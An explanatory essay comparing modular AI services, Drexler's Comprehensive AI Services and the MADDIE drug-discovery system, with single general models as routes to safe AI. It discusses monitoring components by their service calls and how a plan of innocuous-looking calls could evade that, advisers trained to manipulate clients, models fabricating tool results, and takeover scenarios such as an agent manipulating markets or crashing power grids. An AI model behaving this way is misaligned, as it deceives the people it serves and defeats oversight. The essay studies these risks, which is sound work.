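# AI built from separate, readable services or from one general model: which is the safer architecture?

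## What is being compared: one general model or a system of parts

A long-running proposal in AI safety is to build a highly capable AI from components that each have a limited job and known inputs and outputs, instead of training one general-purpose model that plans and acts by itself. The best-known version is Comprehensive AI Services, which Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his later open agency model, separate components propose, criticise and carry out plans. The dispute is about whether such systems are safer and what their drawbacks are.

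### One drug search, done two ways

Early drug discovery illustrates the difference. A chemist picks a protein involved in a disease and looks for a small molecule that binds to it, does little damage elsewhere in the body, and can be made. *MADDIE* (Liu, Averly and colleagues, 2026) turns this task into a computer benchmark. For each of 50 target proteins, a system has to deliver 100 molecules that each meet eight requirements, including predicted binding strength, three predicted toxicities and a synthesis route that software can find. The cut-offs come from drugs on the US market.

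The simplest approach is to ask one general language model for the molecules. Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, and filtered its answers. No molecules passed the filter for 47 of the 50 targets. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a far larger model, produced usable molecules for 38 targets, with about 23 for each.

MADDIE is a system of five components that all run on the same Qwen3-30B. HitIdentifier generates candidate molecules, and LeadOptimizer modifies those that fall short. Synthesizer looks for ways to make the candidates or proposes close relatives that a laboratory could make. Evaluator measures their properties. The Orchestrator keeps a record of the molecules found so far and picks which of the other four components runs next. MADDIE delivered all 100 molecules for all 50 targets.

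The bare model and MADDIE differed in more than how the work was divided, so the gap between 3 and 50 doesn't measure the value of dividing it. The bare model could not measure anything while it generated, and it got about 100 tries per target, while MADDIE went through an average of 1,044 candidates with feedback along the way. MADDIE also releases only molecules that have passed the kinds of measurement the benchmark scores, so a perfect pass rate is close to guaranteed. The results are predictions without laboratory tests, although a chemist reviewed some of the molecules for Alzheimer's targets.

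Single agents with tools are a fairer comparison. LIDDIA, one language-model agent that calls chemistry software, averaged 28 satisfying molecules over 49 targets. *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery* (2025) introduces AgentD as one agent for everything from database searches to refining molecules, and it averaged 44 over 35 targets. Prompt-to-Pill divides its work among several agents, as MADDIE does, but averaged fewer than 3 over 31 targets. So dividing the work doesn't by itself improve results much here. Tools, feedback and a strict rule about what may leave the system probably explain much of MADDIE's lead.

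Liu and colleagues also tested the system without the Orchestrator, running the four workers repeatedly in a fixed order. It still found 100 molecules for every target, but it had to generate about 67% more candidates. On this task, then, the planning component made the search more efficient, but a much more predictable routine could do the same job.

### Models, agents, services and scaffolds

A model is a trained network, which consists of a large set of fixed numbers and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. A monolithic model is one large network that handles many kinds of task and has no internal division that its builders designed or can read. A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that calls it, passes text along and gives it tools. For example, Qwen3-30B is the same model when it answers a single request and when it runs as MADDIE, but the scaffold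 is different.

Drexler said in a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, that nobody has a sharp definition of "agent". He was inclined to use the word for a system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, and that plans and interacts with the world. A unitary agent is a single system that holds the goals, makes the plans and carries them out itself.

Drexler defines a service as a task performed for a client, typically one that delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. Some service providers are agents, such as self-driving cars, but a translation system is not. It takes in one string of characters and puts out another. It may need to know a lot of chemistry to translate a chemistry book well, and it could translate better than any human, yet it has no plan for the world and stops when the text ends. Drexler uses this case to argue that high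 capability and agency are separate properties.

Two kinds of compute come up throughout the debate. Training compute is the total arithmetic done once to produce a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is the arithmetic done each time the model is used. MADDIE's five components share one trained network, so splitting the system into components adds no training compute for that network. But every message between components requires running the network again, which adds inference compute.

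### Dividing by task, by role and by internals

People mean at least three things by an AI made of parts. Division by task gives different components different kinds of work, such as translating or planning a route. Division by role splits a single piece of work, whatever it is, among a proposer, a critic and an executor. Division by internals means that the computation inside one network breaks up into circuits whose function a person can read.

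A system can have one of these without the others. In MADDIE, for example, the workers have different tasks, and there is some division by role, since the Orchestrator directs and the Evaluator judges. But every component runs on the same opaque network, and the five-part design doesn't make that network more readable.

Other combinations are possible. A phone app that transcribes speech, translates it and reads it aloud has three components with separate tasks but no critic. Two copies of one general model, where one drafts any plan a user asks for and the other looks for flaws in it, have separate roles but aren't divided by task. A perfectly readable network could still be a unitary agent. Its operators could see what it was doing, but that alone wouldn't be enough to stop it.

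Having parts inside a network does not make it readable. Drexler describes a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sends sentence fragments to a few small "expert" networks chosen from thousands. During training, the experts specialised in odd patterns of grammar and meaning that no engineer had assigned. The experts do divide the labour, but this division does little to help an overseer understand the system.

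### Functional transparency and internal interpretability

Functional transparency means knowing what passes between components and what each can do. Internal interpretability means being able to read the computation inside a component. Drexler's case depends on functional transparency. He thought it unwise to count on neural networks becoming readable, and argued that a good deal of control is possible even if they don't.

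Drexler argues that a component can't act on knowledge it never received, in training or in use, except to the extent that it can infer that knowledge from what it does have. It also can't pass on knowledge it never had, even if it communicates in a code that nobody understands. Builders can also watch which services a system calls. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it starts using services for synthesising neurotoxins, something is wrong, and an overseer can notice this without decoding the system's internal representations.

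MADDIE illustrates how much can be learned from the traffic between a system's parts. By counting that traffic, Liu and colleagues found that the Evaluator ran next after 97% of HitIdentifier's turns and after all of LeadOptimizer's. They also found that HitIdentifier sent the Evaluator an average of 541 molecules per target, of which about 22 ended up meeting every requirement. For one target, the Orchestrator never called LeadOptimizer. The log shows that this happened, but to learn why, someone would have to read the computation inside Qwen3-30B or trust the model's own explanation.

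Drexler also argued that a component will lack skills far from its job. A vision system, for example, can't prove theorems. That's plausible for a network trained on one job under pressure to waste nothing, but it isn't true of a general model that has been assigned a role. MADDIE's Evaluator retains all of Qwen3-30B's knowledge and skills, and the scaffold limits only its instructions, its tools and the messages it receives. This is a weaker bound than the one Drexler described, because it restricts what the component can reach without removing any of its abilities.

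### The safety hope as four claims

The case for building from parts comes down to four claims, and each could turn out false:

- Parts can be bounded. A component cannot do or reach things outside its specification, even when its inputs push it to.
- Parts can be tested. A component's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in the assembled system.
- Parts can check each other. One component catches another's errors or misconduct often enough to matter.
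- The whole inherits these properties from the parts.

Drexler lists several practical ways to bound a component without reading its network. Developers can restrict what information goes into it, compress it into a smaller model, train it on a narrow curriculum, or restore it to a saved state between jobs so that it accumulates nothing. Testers can then try to get it to do something outside its remit.

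Drexler also expects separate testing to give cleaner results, since a component without wider goals has less reason to deceive its examiners. But those results may not carry over to the assembled system. Van Weesep, Genheden and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Modularity of Agentic Systems for Drug Discovery*, tried different language models, agent types and instructions in a system that operates chemistry tools. The effect of new instructions depended on the question and the model, and they concluded that one cannot simply replace components without re-engineering. They measured answer quality, as scored by another language model, rather than safety, so this is only suggestive. Still, if a component performs differently when the components around it change, its safety results may not hold either.

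Checking is where a little arithmetic helps. Let $p$ be the probability that a proposer produces a bad output, and $m$ the probability that the checker misses it, given that the output is bad. A bad output gets through with probability

$$P(\text{failure}) = p \cdot m$$

If the proposer's output is bad with probability $p = 1/100$ and the checker misses a bad output with probability $m = 1/10$, one output in a thousand is bad and undetected. But $m$ has to be the miss rate for the mistakes this particular proposer makes. If the proposer and checker share a blind spot, $m$ for those mistakes is close to 1 and the checker catches almost none of them, however well it scores on mistakes in general. Drexler therefore treats diversity among systems as essential to independent checks.

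MADDIE has no such diversity in its language model, but its checks use measurement software as well as the model's output. Even with such software, errors can get through. LIDDIA could measure binding strength while it worked, yet about 17% of its output molecules missed the binding requirement. Liu and colleagues suspect that the language model misread or made up tool results. MADDIE guards against this by accepting a molecule only after both Evaluator and Synthesizer have assessed it.

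Inheritance is the weakest of the four claims, and Drexler doesn't assert it. He writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, expects perverse interactions among services to be routine, and asks for research into when coupled services start to behave like an agent. MADDIE is a small example of how this can happen. Each worker finishes its job and returns a result. The Orchestrator and the loop around it keep a memory, change approach and continue until they have 100 molecules. The whole system is an agent by Drexler's own loose definition, even if each worker looks like a service. Its goal is modest and its stopping point is clear, so the example isn't alarming. But testing only the four workers would miss the part of the system that pursues the goal.

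### Why theorists started from a single agent

Before 2019, the standard picture of advanced AI was a rational agent, which chooses actions to maximise a utility function, a numerical score over possible outcomes. The main statement of this picture was Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* describes as a readable overview of the field's thinking up to then. Drexler explains the picture's appeal by noting that early AI was rudimentary and gave few hints about what advanced systems would look like, so theorists abstracted from the intelligent systems they did know, human beings.

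Two further ideas made this agent look likely and dangerous. In 1966 I. J. Good had suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and it seemed natural to imagine that whole process happening inside one self-improving system. Bostrom then argued that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, and that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. On these assumptions, one powerful agent with a slightly wrong goal is enough to cause a catastrophe. A single agent is also easier to theorise about than a messy system of components, which probably added to the idea's appeal.

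One stock example was medical research. Drexler quotes a draft paper by Soares in which a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer, might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler answers that nobody would develop cancer research as one task for one machine. Laboratory work, funding decisions, clinical trials and regulatory review are already separate jobs, and the law requires human oversight of some of them. This is a good reply to the story of a single machine with a single instruction, but it is less clear that developers would keep the jobs separate once one general model could do them all.

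## 2019: Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler circulated *Reframing Superintelligence* as a series of shared documents between December 2016 and November 2018, and the finished report has 40 sections that overlap considerably. Its central idea is that AI could come to do nearly everything without any single system being able to. Many services would each handle some of the tasks, and some of them would build new services when needed. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In his 2018 talk, he said that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI of human-like breadth. He avoided the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent. His reasons for expecting the services to stay separate start with how people make AI systems.

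### Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

Good's intelligence explosion needs machines that design better machines. Drexler accepts in sections 1 and 10 that this could happen, but doubts that a single self-improving machine would do it. AI research consists of many tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. If AI can eventually take over any human task, it can take over these too, one at a time, and automating each one speeds up work on the rest.

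Drexler could point to early cases from 2017, in which automated search found better designs for neural networks and better versions of the algorithm that adjusts a network's numbers during training. In the talk, he recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing hyperparameters, the settings developers fix before training, would require human judgement. DeepMind then published a paper in which an automated method chose them better than people did. Humans still had to define what these programs searched through, and he expected more basic innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

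In this process, the technology improves without any program having to modify itself. One program proposes network designs, another trains them and a third tests them, and the best results become tools for the next round. Each program stays the same until developers replace it. Drexler adds that packing all of this into one agent wouldn't make it simpler, because the agent would still have to do everything a research community does, within a single system that can also act on its own.

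Section 11 uses the standard takeover story to argue for services. In that story, a system becomes very good at designing AI before it understands the world well enough to seize control of it. So for a while, developers would have a powerful AI designer that couldn't yet threaten them, and they could use it to speed up their ordinary, visible research. This seems right if a system gains the skills in that order. But if the same training taught it to design AI and to manipulate people at about the same time, the safe interval might be very short or not exist.

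Drexler also separates learning from acting, which go together in humans. A manufacturer of self-driving cars can pool the experience of $N$ cars, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to all of them, so no car has to learn from its own trips. The time needed to gather a given amount of experience then falls in proportion to $1/N$, as does each car's share of the training cost. If engineers promptly correct every new kind of error after it first occurs, any particular car has at most about a $1/N$ chance of encountering a given kind. The separation also has a safety benefit, because the released version doesn't change in use and cars on the road therefore run the same version that the manufacturer tested.

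In section 24, Drexler responds to the worry that competition would push people out of fast automated research by distinguishing three kinds of human involvement. Participation means doing some of the work inside the research loop, which can slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. Monitoring means watching information flows, resource use and the abilities of new components, so that someone can step in. He argues that guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop and don't have to delay it.

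If human work takes up a tenth of the time in each research cycle, automating everything else can make the cycle at most ten times as fast, so there would be strong pressure to remove that tenth. Drexler's answer works for monitoring but less well for intervening, because if a monitor has to approve a component before the next round uses it, that round has to wait. He says that policies for such interventions would have to come from later experience and safety research. His argument is stronger for applications, where finding out what people want is part of making the product, so removing people would make the product worse.

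### Building a service on demand

A comprehensive set of AI services has to include developing new services. Section 12 breaks this down into ordinary engineering steps: working out what the client wants, defining the function, designing and building a system, testing it, deploying it, collecting feedback and upgrading it. Different AI systems could handle different steps, with people involved wherever they are useful.

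Engineering design is his most detailed example, in section 26. A client tells a conversational component what they want, and it turns the request into an informal concept. Another component converts the concept into technical specifications and refines them with the client. A search component then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. Good designs go into a shared library for reuse. Before anyone builds a design, further systems screen it and compare it with competing proposals.

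Drexler chose this case because a useful design service has to model the world, make plans and talk persuasively with people, the same abilities that earlier theorists had expected to produce a scheming agent. He replies that no component in the layout has the job of improving itself or steering the world toward some preferred state.

Even so, a system that gives advice could learn to manipulate the people it advises. Section 25 has a neat answer to this, which a little notation makes clearer. Let $u(m)$ be the expected value of the result if a client follows advice $m$, and let $a(m)$ be the probability that the client follows it. Suppose that rejected advice is worth nothing. If developers train the adviser on results, it learns to maximise

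$$a(m)\,u(m)$$

and it can do that by making the advice harder to refuse. For example, an honest plan worth 10 that clients accept half the time scores 5. A plan worth 8 with a misleading pitch that persuades 90% of clients scores 7.2, so training favours the misleading pitch. If developers instead score the adviser only on how well things go given that the client accepts, it maximises $u(m)$ alone. The honest plan wins by 10 to 8, and persuasion earns nothing.

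This removes one incentive to deceive, but only if someone can estimate $u(m)$ without the adviser's help. Drexler also points out that the market may undo this benefit. If developers compete for users who prefer appealing advice, the most seductive adviser may win even though nobody trained it directly on acceptance.

As another safeguard for services that plan, Drexler proposes a separate model that predicts what people would approve of. Developers could train it on news, fiction, court records and advice columns, and invite the public to find cases that fool it. A planning system could then check its proposals against these predictions. The model would predict whether people would approve of an outcome, but not which outcome a plan would have. As he notes, it could therefore catch a plan whose intended results are horrible but miss one that goes wrong in a way nobody foresaw.

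### Tiling the space of tasks

A system with thousands of services needs a way to choose which one should handle a request. In section 39, Drexler proposes using embeddings, which neural networks already use to represent things such as images, sentences and products. An embedding is a list of numbers that gives each thing a position in a space with tens to thousands of dimensions, and training places similar things near each other. Tasks and services would have positions in a shared space, and a request would go to the services nearest to it.

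A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a request with embedding $q$ and a service with embedding $k$, it is

$$\text{sim}(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Take a request at $(3,4)$ and two services, at $(4,3)$ and $(4,-3)$. The similarities are $24/25=0.96$ and $0$, so the request goes to the service at $(4,3)$. In a real system, the coordinates would together encode features such as the kind of task, its subject, the form of the output and how quickly the client needs it. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity close to 0, so a clearly higher value is unlikely to be due to chance.

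Each service handles a narrow or broad range of tasks, and some requests will fall outside every service's range. For these, Drexler proposes services that build other services. One might use a general learning method to train a new system for the request. It can cover a wide range of tasks, but the first client has to wait and supply data and computing power. If that fails, a broader and slower layer of automated research could look for new network designs or training methods. Once a new service exists, later clients can use it for similar requests.

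Drexler uses the tile picture as a way of thinking about the system and embeddings as a way of building it, and says the picture would still hold if another matching method worked better. His evidence for embeddings is indirect. Researchers had aligned recipes with images and questions with factual statements. Alibaba was matching customers to products at a scale of billions, using a search method that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds. These examples make matching at scale plausible, but they don't show that a system could break a hard problem into the right requests or combine the answers properly, which are probably the harder parts. The search would also always find a nearest service, even if it wasn't good enough, so the system needs a way to recognise when no suitable service exists.

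The tiling picture also sets no limit on the size of a tile. Drexler expected many tiles of moderate size because he thought it implausible that one network would be best at both Go and translation. He also thought end-to-end training would supply components for a system of services without replacing it. But a single network that handled almost every request well would still fit the picture, as one enormous tile. Tiling explains how narrow services could add up to general ability, but it is not in itself a reason to keep them narrow.

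### Bounding components that nobody can read

Because Drexler expects the components to stay opaque, the controls he describes in sections 8, 9 and 12 mostly act from outside. Developers can limit a component's information, size and memory, as well as the time and computing power it uses. Inference can recover only some of the information withheld from a component. Drexler's example is that nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language.

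Section 9 also describes a way to make skills visible. If developers give a planning system access to a good external physics simulator and penalise the planner for its size during training, the penalty discourages it from developing a simulator of its own. The planner would call the external simulator instead, and the calls would appear in a log. Outsiders can also test what information an unreadable signal contains by training another network to extract it. If that network can recognise objects from the signal, the signal contains image information. Drexler limits this test to signals that nobody has deliberately disguised.

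His most distinctive claim is that stronger optimisation can make a system safer. Many theorists had treated "optimisation power" as a measure of danger. In section 8 Drexler observes that optimising for one job usually removes the ability to do others: a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. His argument can be written as a quantity for training to minimise:

$$J = L + \lambda R + \mu E$$

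Here $L$ measures how badly the system does its task, $R$ is the resources it uses and $E$ is its unwanted side effects. A system that spends computation on anything outside its task raises $R$ without reducing $L$, so optimisation removes that activity. Developers choose the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and can set the weight on resources much higher than the real price of computing if they want a leaner component.

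This also explains why Drexler doesn't expect a bounded service to seek power. Around 1990 Marvin Minsky, his doctoral committee chair, remarked to him that even the goal of playing the best possible chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. In section 19 Drexler replies that such behaviour helps only with goals that extend into the future without limit. A system that has to translate one sentence using few resources and then stop would waste effort by acquiring more. He grants that a whole economy of services would still tend to acquire resources and improve its technology, as today's economy does, but he doesn't think this gives the economy a will of its own.

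The optimisation argument is reasonable, but it depends on two conditions that may be hard to meet. Somebody has to be able to measure $E$, and people can't easily estimate the harm from side effects they haven't thought of. Unwanted abilities also have to use enough resources for the penalty on $R$ to remove them. When a developer reuses a large network for a small job, as in MADDIE, removing its spare abilities may cost more than it saves.

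Drexler's own example of translation poses a further problem for limiting what a service knows, because good translation depends on broad knowledge. For such services, he relies on training for a narrow task rather than on narrow knowledge. He also expects the best division of expertise among modules to be "soft" and chosen by developers for efficiency, so the boundaries may not be where a safety team would have put them.

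### The toxin alarm

The food-production example in section 9.7 combines the tiles with the boundary controls. Each call the food system makes to another service has a position in task space. Over time, these calls should cluster in regions such as food preparation and delivery, forming a footprint of the system's normal work. A call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins would fall far outside that footprint.

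Operators could use this to block the food system from reaching that region, or to allow the call and warn a human. Drexler calls this sort of monitoring "a kind of 'mind reading'", because the pattern of calls shows what sort of problem the system is working on.

The example is easy because the forbidden service has an obvious label. A food company might have a good reason to ask about toxins, such as testing for contamination, and operators would learn to ignore the alarm if it were false too often. A more worrying possibility is that a harmful plan could consist of calls that each look normal. An alarm based on distance alone would miss it, so a monitor would have to judge the calls together. The alarm also fails if the food system can do the chemistry itself, so it matters a lot whether training really removes spare skills. Drexler says only that a call like the one in the example "might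 trigger a warning", and he doesn't claim that any particular control is necessary or sufficient.

### Why build an AGI agent at all?

Section 12 is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". In it, Drexler responds to two common reasons for thinking that someone will inevitably build such agents. The first is that AI that improves itself would almost automatically turn into an agent, and the second is that an agent would be so useful that nobody could resist building it. He answers that automated research can improve AI without creating an agent, and that people value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. If services can do all of that, an agent with its own open-ended goals adds risk but little value.

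Part of this is true by definition, because section 13 counts coordinating all the other services behind one seamless interface as a service too. Anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something that CAIS couldn't has therefore either misunderstood the model or thinks it unworkable. The more interesting question is whether a system of services could match a unified agent in cost, speed and quality, and the report offers arguments about this but no measurements. Drexler expects modular systems to do better because developers can test, reuse and replace the components. He says much less about the overhead of passing work between them.

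Competition is the obvious reason to doubt Drexler, because a company or an army that lets AI decide might beat one that waits for people. In section 27 he accepts this for fast, tactical decisions such as missile defence and financial trading. He thinks strategy is different because it unfolds slowly, leaders like to keep their power, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could equally well offer them several excellent options.

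This is plausible for decisions that take weeks. It is less plausible when, as Drexler imagines, a leader under time pressure scans a menu of options and makes "a quick, gut choice". In that case, whoever or whatever wrote the menu has made most of the decision, even though the leader is formally in charge.

Drexler writes that AGI agents will probably arrive "unless actively prevented", because scientific curiosity and an old dream are strong motives for building them. But he argues that they could arrive late, in a world that already has very capable services for security and advice.

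### The risks Drexler concedes

Section 14 says that the services model "brings ample risks", and lists them:

- People could use AI-building services to make the dangerous, self-modifying agents that CAIS makes unnecessary.
- Criminals and hostile states could use advanced services to do deliberate harm.
- Useful services could disrupt employment, privacy or military security without anyone intending it.
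- Companies could build services that people enjoy and that harm them. Elsewhere he mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training goals included both emotional support and keeping conversations going for as long as possible.
- Services that interact could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

Drexler gives an example in section 18. Someone gives a system free use of the internet and trains it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Here the reward depends on how much money reaches certain accounts. The system could bet that a company's shares will fall, then cause the fall by manipulating news or crashing a power grid. It might do this with ordinary AI services that other people built for good purposes. So a client with an open-ended goal can combine services into an unbounded system, even if each service is well bounded.

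In section 12, Drexler admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. This matters because a rule that allowed services and banned agents would need a test to tell them apart. He wants research on how to design stable and transparent systems and on when combined services become agent-like. He thinks such problems would be easier to handle than a single hostile superintelligence, because developers would meet small failures first and could avoid the designs that caused them. That's a reasonable hope where failures are frequent and visible, but learning from small failures gives less protection against a rare failure that does great damage the first time.

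Drexler's main defence against dangerous agents is other AI. If powerful services come first, defenders could use them to analyse threats, gather intelligence and prepare responses, with far more resources than a newly built agent would have. He also argues that diverse systems needn't collude against their users. But somebody has to pay for this defence and deploy it in time. Drexler says that AI-driven progress could bring both conventional and extreme risks sooner than people expect. He also estimates that affordable computers might already exceed the brain's raw capacity, which makes the timing more pressing.

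### Prediction and recommendation

In Section 4, Drexler presents the model as both a description of how AI is developing and a prescription for how developers should proceed. He considers it fortunate that the two agree, since safety measures are easier to adopt when they fit the direction the industry is already taking. But readers can accept either one without the other, so it helps to consider them separately.

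The report predicts that developers will automate AI research piece by piece, that advanced products will consist of specialised components, and that broad superhuman services will come before superhuman AGI agents. It recommends that developers keep to this pattern deliberately, using guidelines that codify good engineering practice, and put more effort into work such as models of human approval. The recommendation does not depend on the prediction being right, and a world heading toward unitary agents might need bounded services even more.

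Some of Drexler's most important sentences combine a forecast about what developers will do with a claim about what is technically possible. He often writes, for example, that services "will (or readily could)" come before AGI agents. If developers build general agents first, the forecast is wrong but the possibility claim could still be true, which makes the whole position hard to refute.

Drexler's claim that safety would require little sacrifice depends on his prediction that developers would choose modular services anyway, for the sake of testing and efficiency. If general systems were easier to build or better at the work, modular services might still be safer, but developers would have to give up some ease or performance to use them.

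## 2019-2023: Objections, and the success of general models

The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably come before any superhuman agent. But they doubted that the services would stay separate once developers could build a more unified system, which they expected to do the work better or more cheaply. The disagreement became much less hypothetical in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a single language model that could do many jobs without retraining.

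### Why a tool might not stay a tool

Before Drexler's report, the usual alternative to an AI agent was a "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea in 2011 and used Google Maps to explain it. The program works out the best route and shows it to the driver, whereas an agent would also drive it. Karnofsky thought that calculation and action are easy to separate in nearly all software, so developers could leave the action to people.

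Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will undo this separation, because people want software to complete tasks for them as well as give good advice. A person who approves every action also slows the process, as a monitor with a veto would in Drexler's research loop. The better the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing that person.

His best evidence comes from "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking the wrong square. This shows that human review can change from preventing errors to causing them. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, while people in a company or a government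 also have to decide what counts as winning.

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses which data to learn from, how long to think and which outside sources to consult can get more out of the same resources. Similarly, a clinical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop with a fraction of the participants that a fixed-size trial needs. He adds a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the set of tools $T$ lies inside the set of agents $A$, and

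$$\max_{a\in A}V(a)\;\ge\;\max_{t\in T}V(t)$$

where $V$ is performance on the task. The inequality compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, though, and developers may find a good tool long before they find a good agent. Gwern himself notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act.

Many of his examples are also choices inside a computation. Attention mechanisms, for instance, let a network give some words in a sentence more weight than others, but a translation system that uses attention still stops when the text ends. Drexler's model has room for such systems, for services that select training data, and for agents with bounded jobs, so the argument about intelligence does little to weaken it.

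The economic argument is more damaging because, if it is right, people will hand over the decisions Drexler wanted them to keep. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AI companies pursue agents because doing so makes business sense and their users want them.

### Knowledge that doesn't split cleanly

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) objects that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

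His example of a task that is hard to divide is the comment he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, reading and general knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote about them. If the first handed over a summary, the second would lack whatever the summary left out, including points whose importance became clear only halfway through the writing.

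Ngo directly challenges functional transparency. He accepts that advanced AI may well have modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, the modules and their connections, because he expects a system that learns its own divisions to do better. He points out that the human brain has lobes, but nobody would call each lobe a service and conclude that the whole is safe.

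People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If a hundred services all need to understand language and reason about causes, it is probably cheaper to build those abilities once. If the shared system can also learn new tasks quickly, as people do, developers save the cost of retraining, and the system starts to resemble the AGI that Drexler hoped to do without.

Finally, something has to combine the services. Ngo expects that an overseer able to do this for any task will need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow its plans for as long as they take. He guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which would return the disagreement to how well a divided system performs. MADDIE's fixed-order test shows that a simple routine can sometimes replace the overseer, but MADDIE does only one kind of job.

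Shah put the case for integration to Drexler. Drexler replied that direct links between skills such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek are likely to be sparse because of the tasks themselves, not the limits of human understanding. He added that services needing closer contact could exchange learned vectors, and that developers could train frequently used combinations together. Shah answered that the more closely developers integrate services, the harder the system becomes to read, because an overseer can no longer be sure what information a component lacks.

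Shah's answer seems right, and it makes Ngo's dilemma more concrete, because the measures that would make a divided system competitive also weaken the boundaries meant to make it safe. How often developers would need those measures is an empirical question. A commenter on the exchange suggested training two networks on different tasks, with connections between their internal layers, to see whether training strengthens the connections. Strong connections between a game-playing network and a Greek translator would be evidence against Drexler's view.

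### The bitter lesson

Two months after Drexler's report, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short argument that many people now use against hand-divided systems. He sees a pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, and it helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes the system.

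In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Search combined with learning from self-play had similar success in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. They lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation.

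Sutton's argument is about built-in human knowledge, so it doesn't directly imply that one network will beat several. A set of services can also learn from data and use more computing power as it gets cheaper. The lesson counts against boundaries chosen because they match how people think about a task, but those are also the boundaries an overseer can most easily understand. The lesson is also a matter of degree, since the vision networks Sutton praises still use convolution, a structure that people designed.

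Shah later stated the claim more carefully. For any task, he expects end-to-end training to do better on cases like those in training once data, computing power and model size pass some threshold. Below that threshold, a structured system usually does better. Harder tasks have higher thresholds, so at any time structured systems would handle the most complex tasks that AI can do, and unified systems would gradually take those tasks over as structured ones moved on to harder ones. He also thinks structured systems cope better with unfamiliar cases. That is a considerable advantage for safety, even if it does little for a product's average score.

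### Drexler's reply on end-to-end training

Drexler had anticipated this objection in section 17 of his report. He accepts there that end-to-end training is powerful and tends to produce black boxes, whose internal components don't correspond to tasks that anyone could test separately. But he doubts that it would produce one system with truly general abilities, and asks what inputs, outputs and objective would train a single network to hold a conversation, drive a car and do AI research, all of them well.

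Research at the time gave him some support. Skills transferred poorly even between similar video games. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games, each game counted points differently, so researchers had to keep adjusting the scores to get a useful training signal.

Drexler also thought that components trained in depth would make the whole system more robust. Children often chase balls on playgrounds but rarely on roads, so a car that learns only from roads may handle the situation badly. A component that models human behaviour in many settings could supply the missing knowledge. He describes reusing such components as a powerful form of transfer learning, which is using what a system learned on one task to improve its performance on another.

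The playground example is a good argument against narrow training, but a weaker one for separate components. A single network that learned from both roads and playgrounds could know about children and balls too. The example supports Drexler only if training one network on such different material doesn't work well, which was still reasonable to believe in 2019.

### Why it pays to train one general model

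GPT-3 provided an answer to Drexler's question about the objective. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text, and because ordinary text contains translations, arguments, computer code and chemistry, this one objective could teach many skills. Developers call this broad first stage of training pretraining. Afterward, a user could often get GPT-3 to do a new task without further training by describing the task or including a few examples in the request.

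Drexler's own report describes an early sign that this might work. In 2016, Google researchers trained a single network to translate 12 language pairs. It had 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), no more than a single-pair network, yet it came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Sentences with the same meaning had similar representations inside the network, whatever their language, so what it learned from one pair could help it with another.

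Transfer makes a general model useful for tasks that have little data of their own. The other advantage is that many tasks can share one training bill. Let $F$ be the cost of pretraining a general model, $a$ the cost of adapting it to one task, and $s$ the cost of building a specialised model instead. For $n$ tasks, the general model is cheaper when

$$F+na<ns,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>\frac{F}{s-a}$$

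Suppose, using invented figures, that pretraining a general model costs $100 million, adapting it to each task costs $10,000, and building a specialised model for each task costs $1 million. The general model becomes cheaper at 102 tasks. For 1,000 tasks, it costs $110 million, while the specialised models cost $1 billion. Drexler had used similar reasoning about fleets of cars, which share the cost of training one driver. In his example, many copies did the same job, whereas GPT-3 extended the saving to many different jobs.

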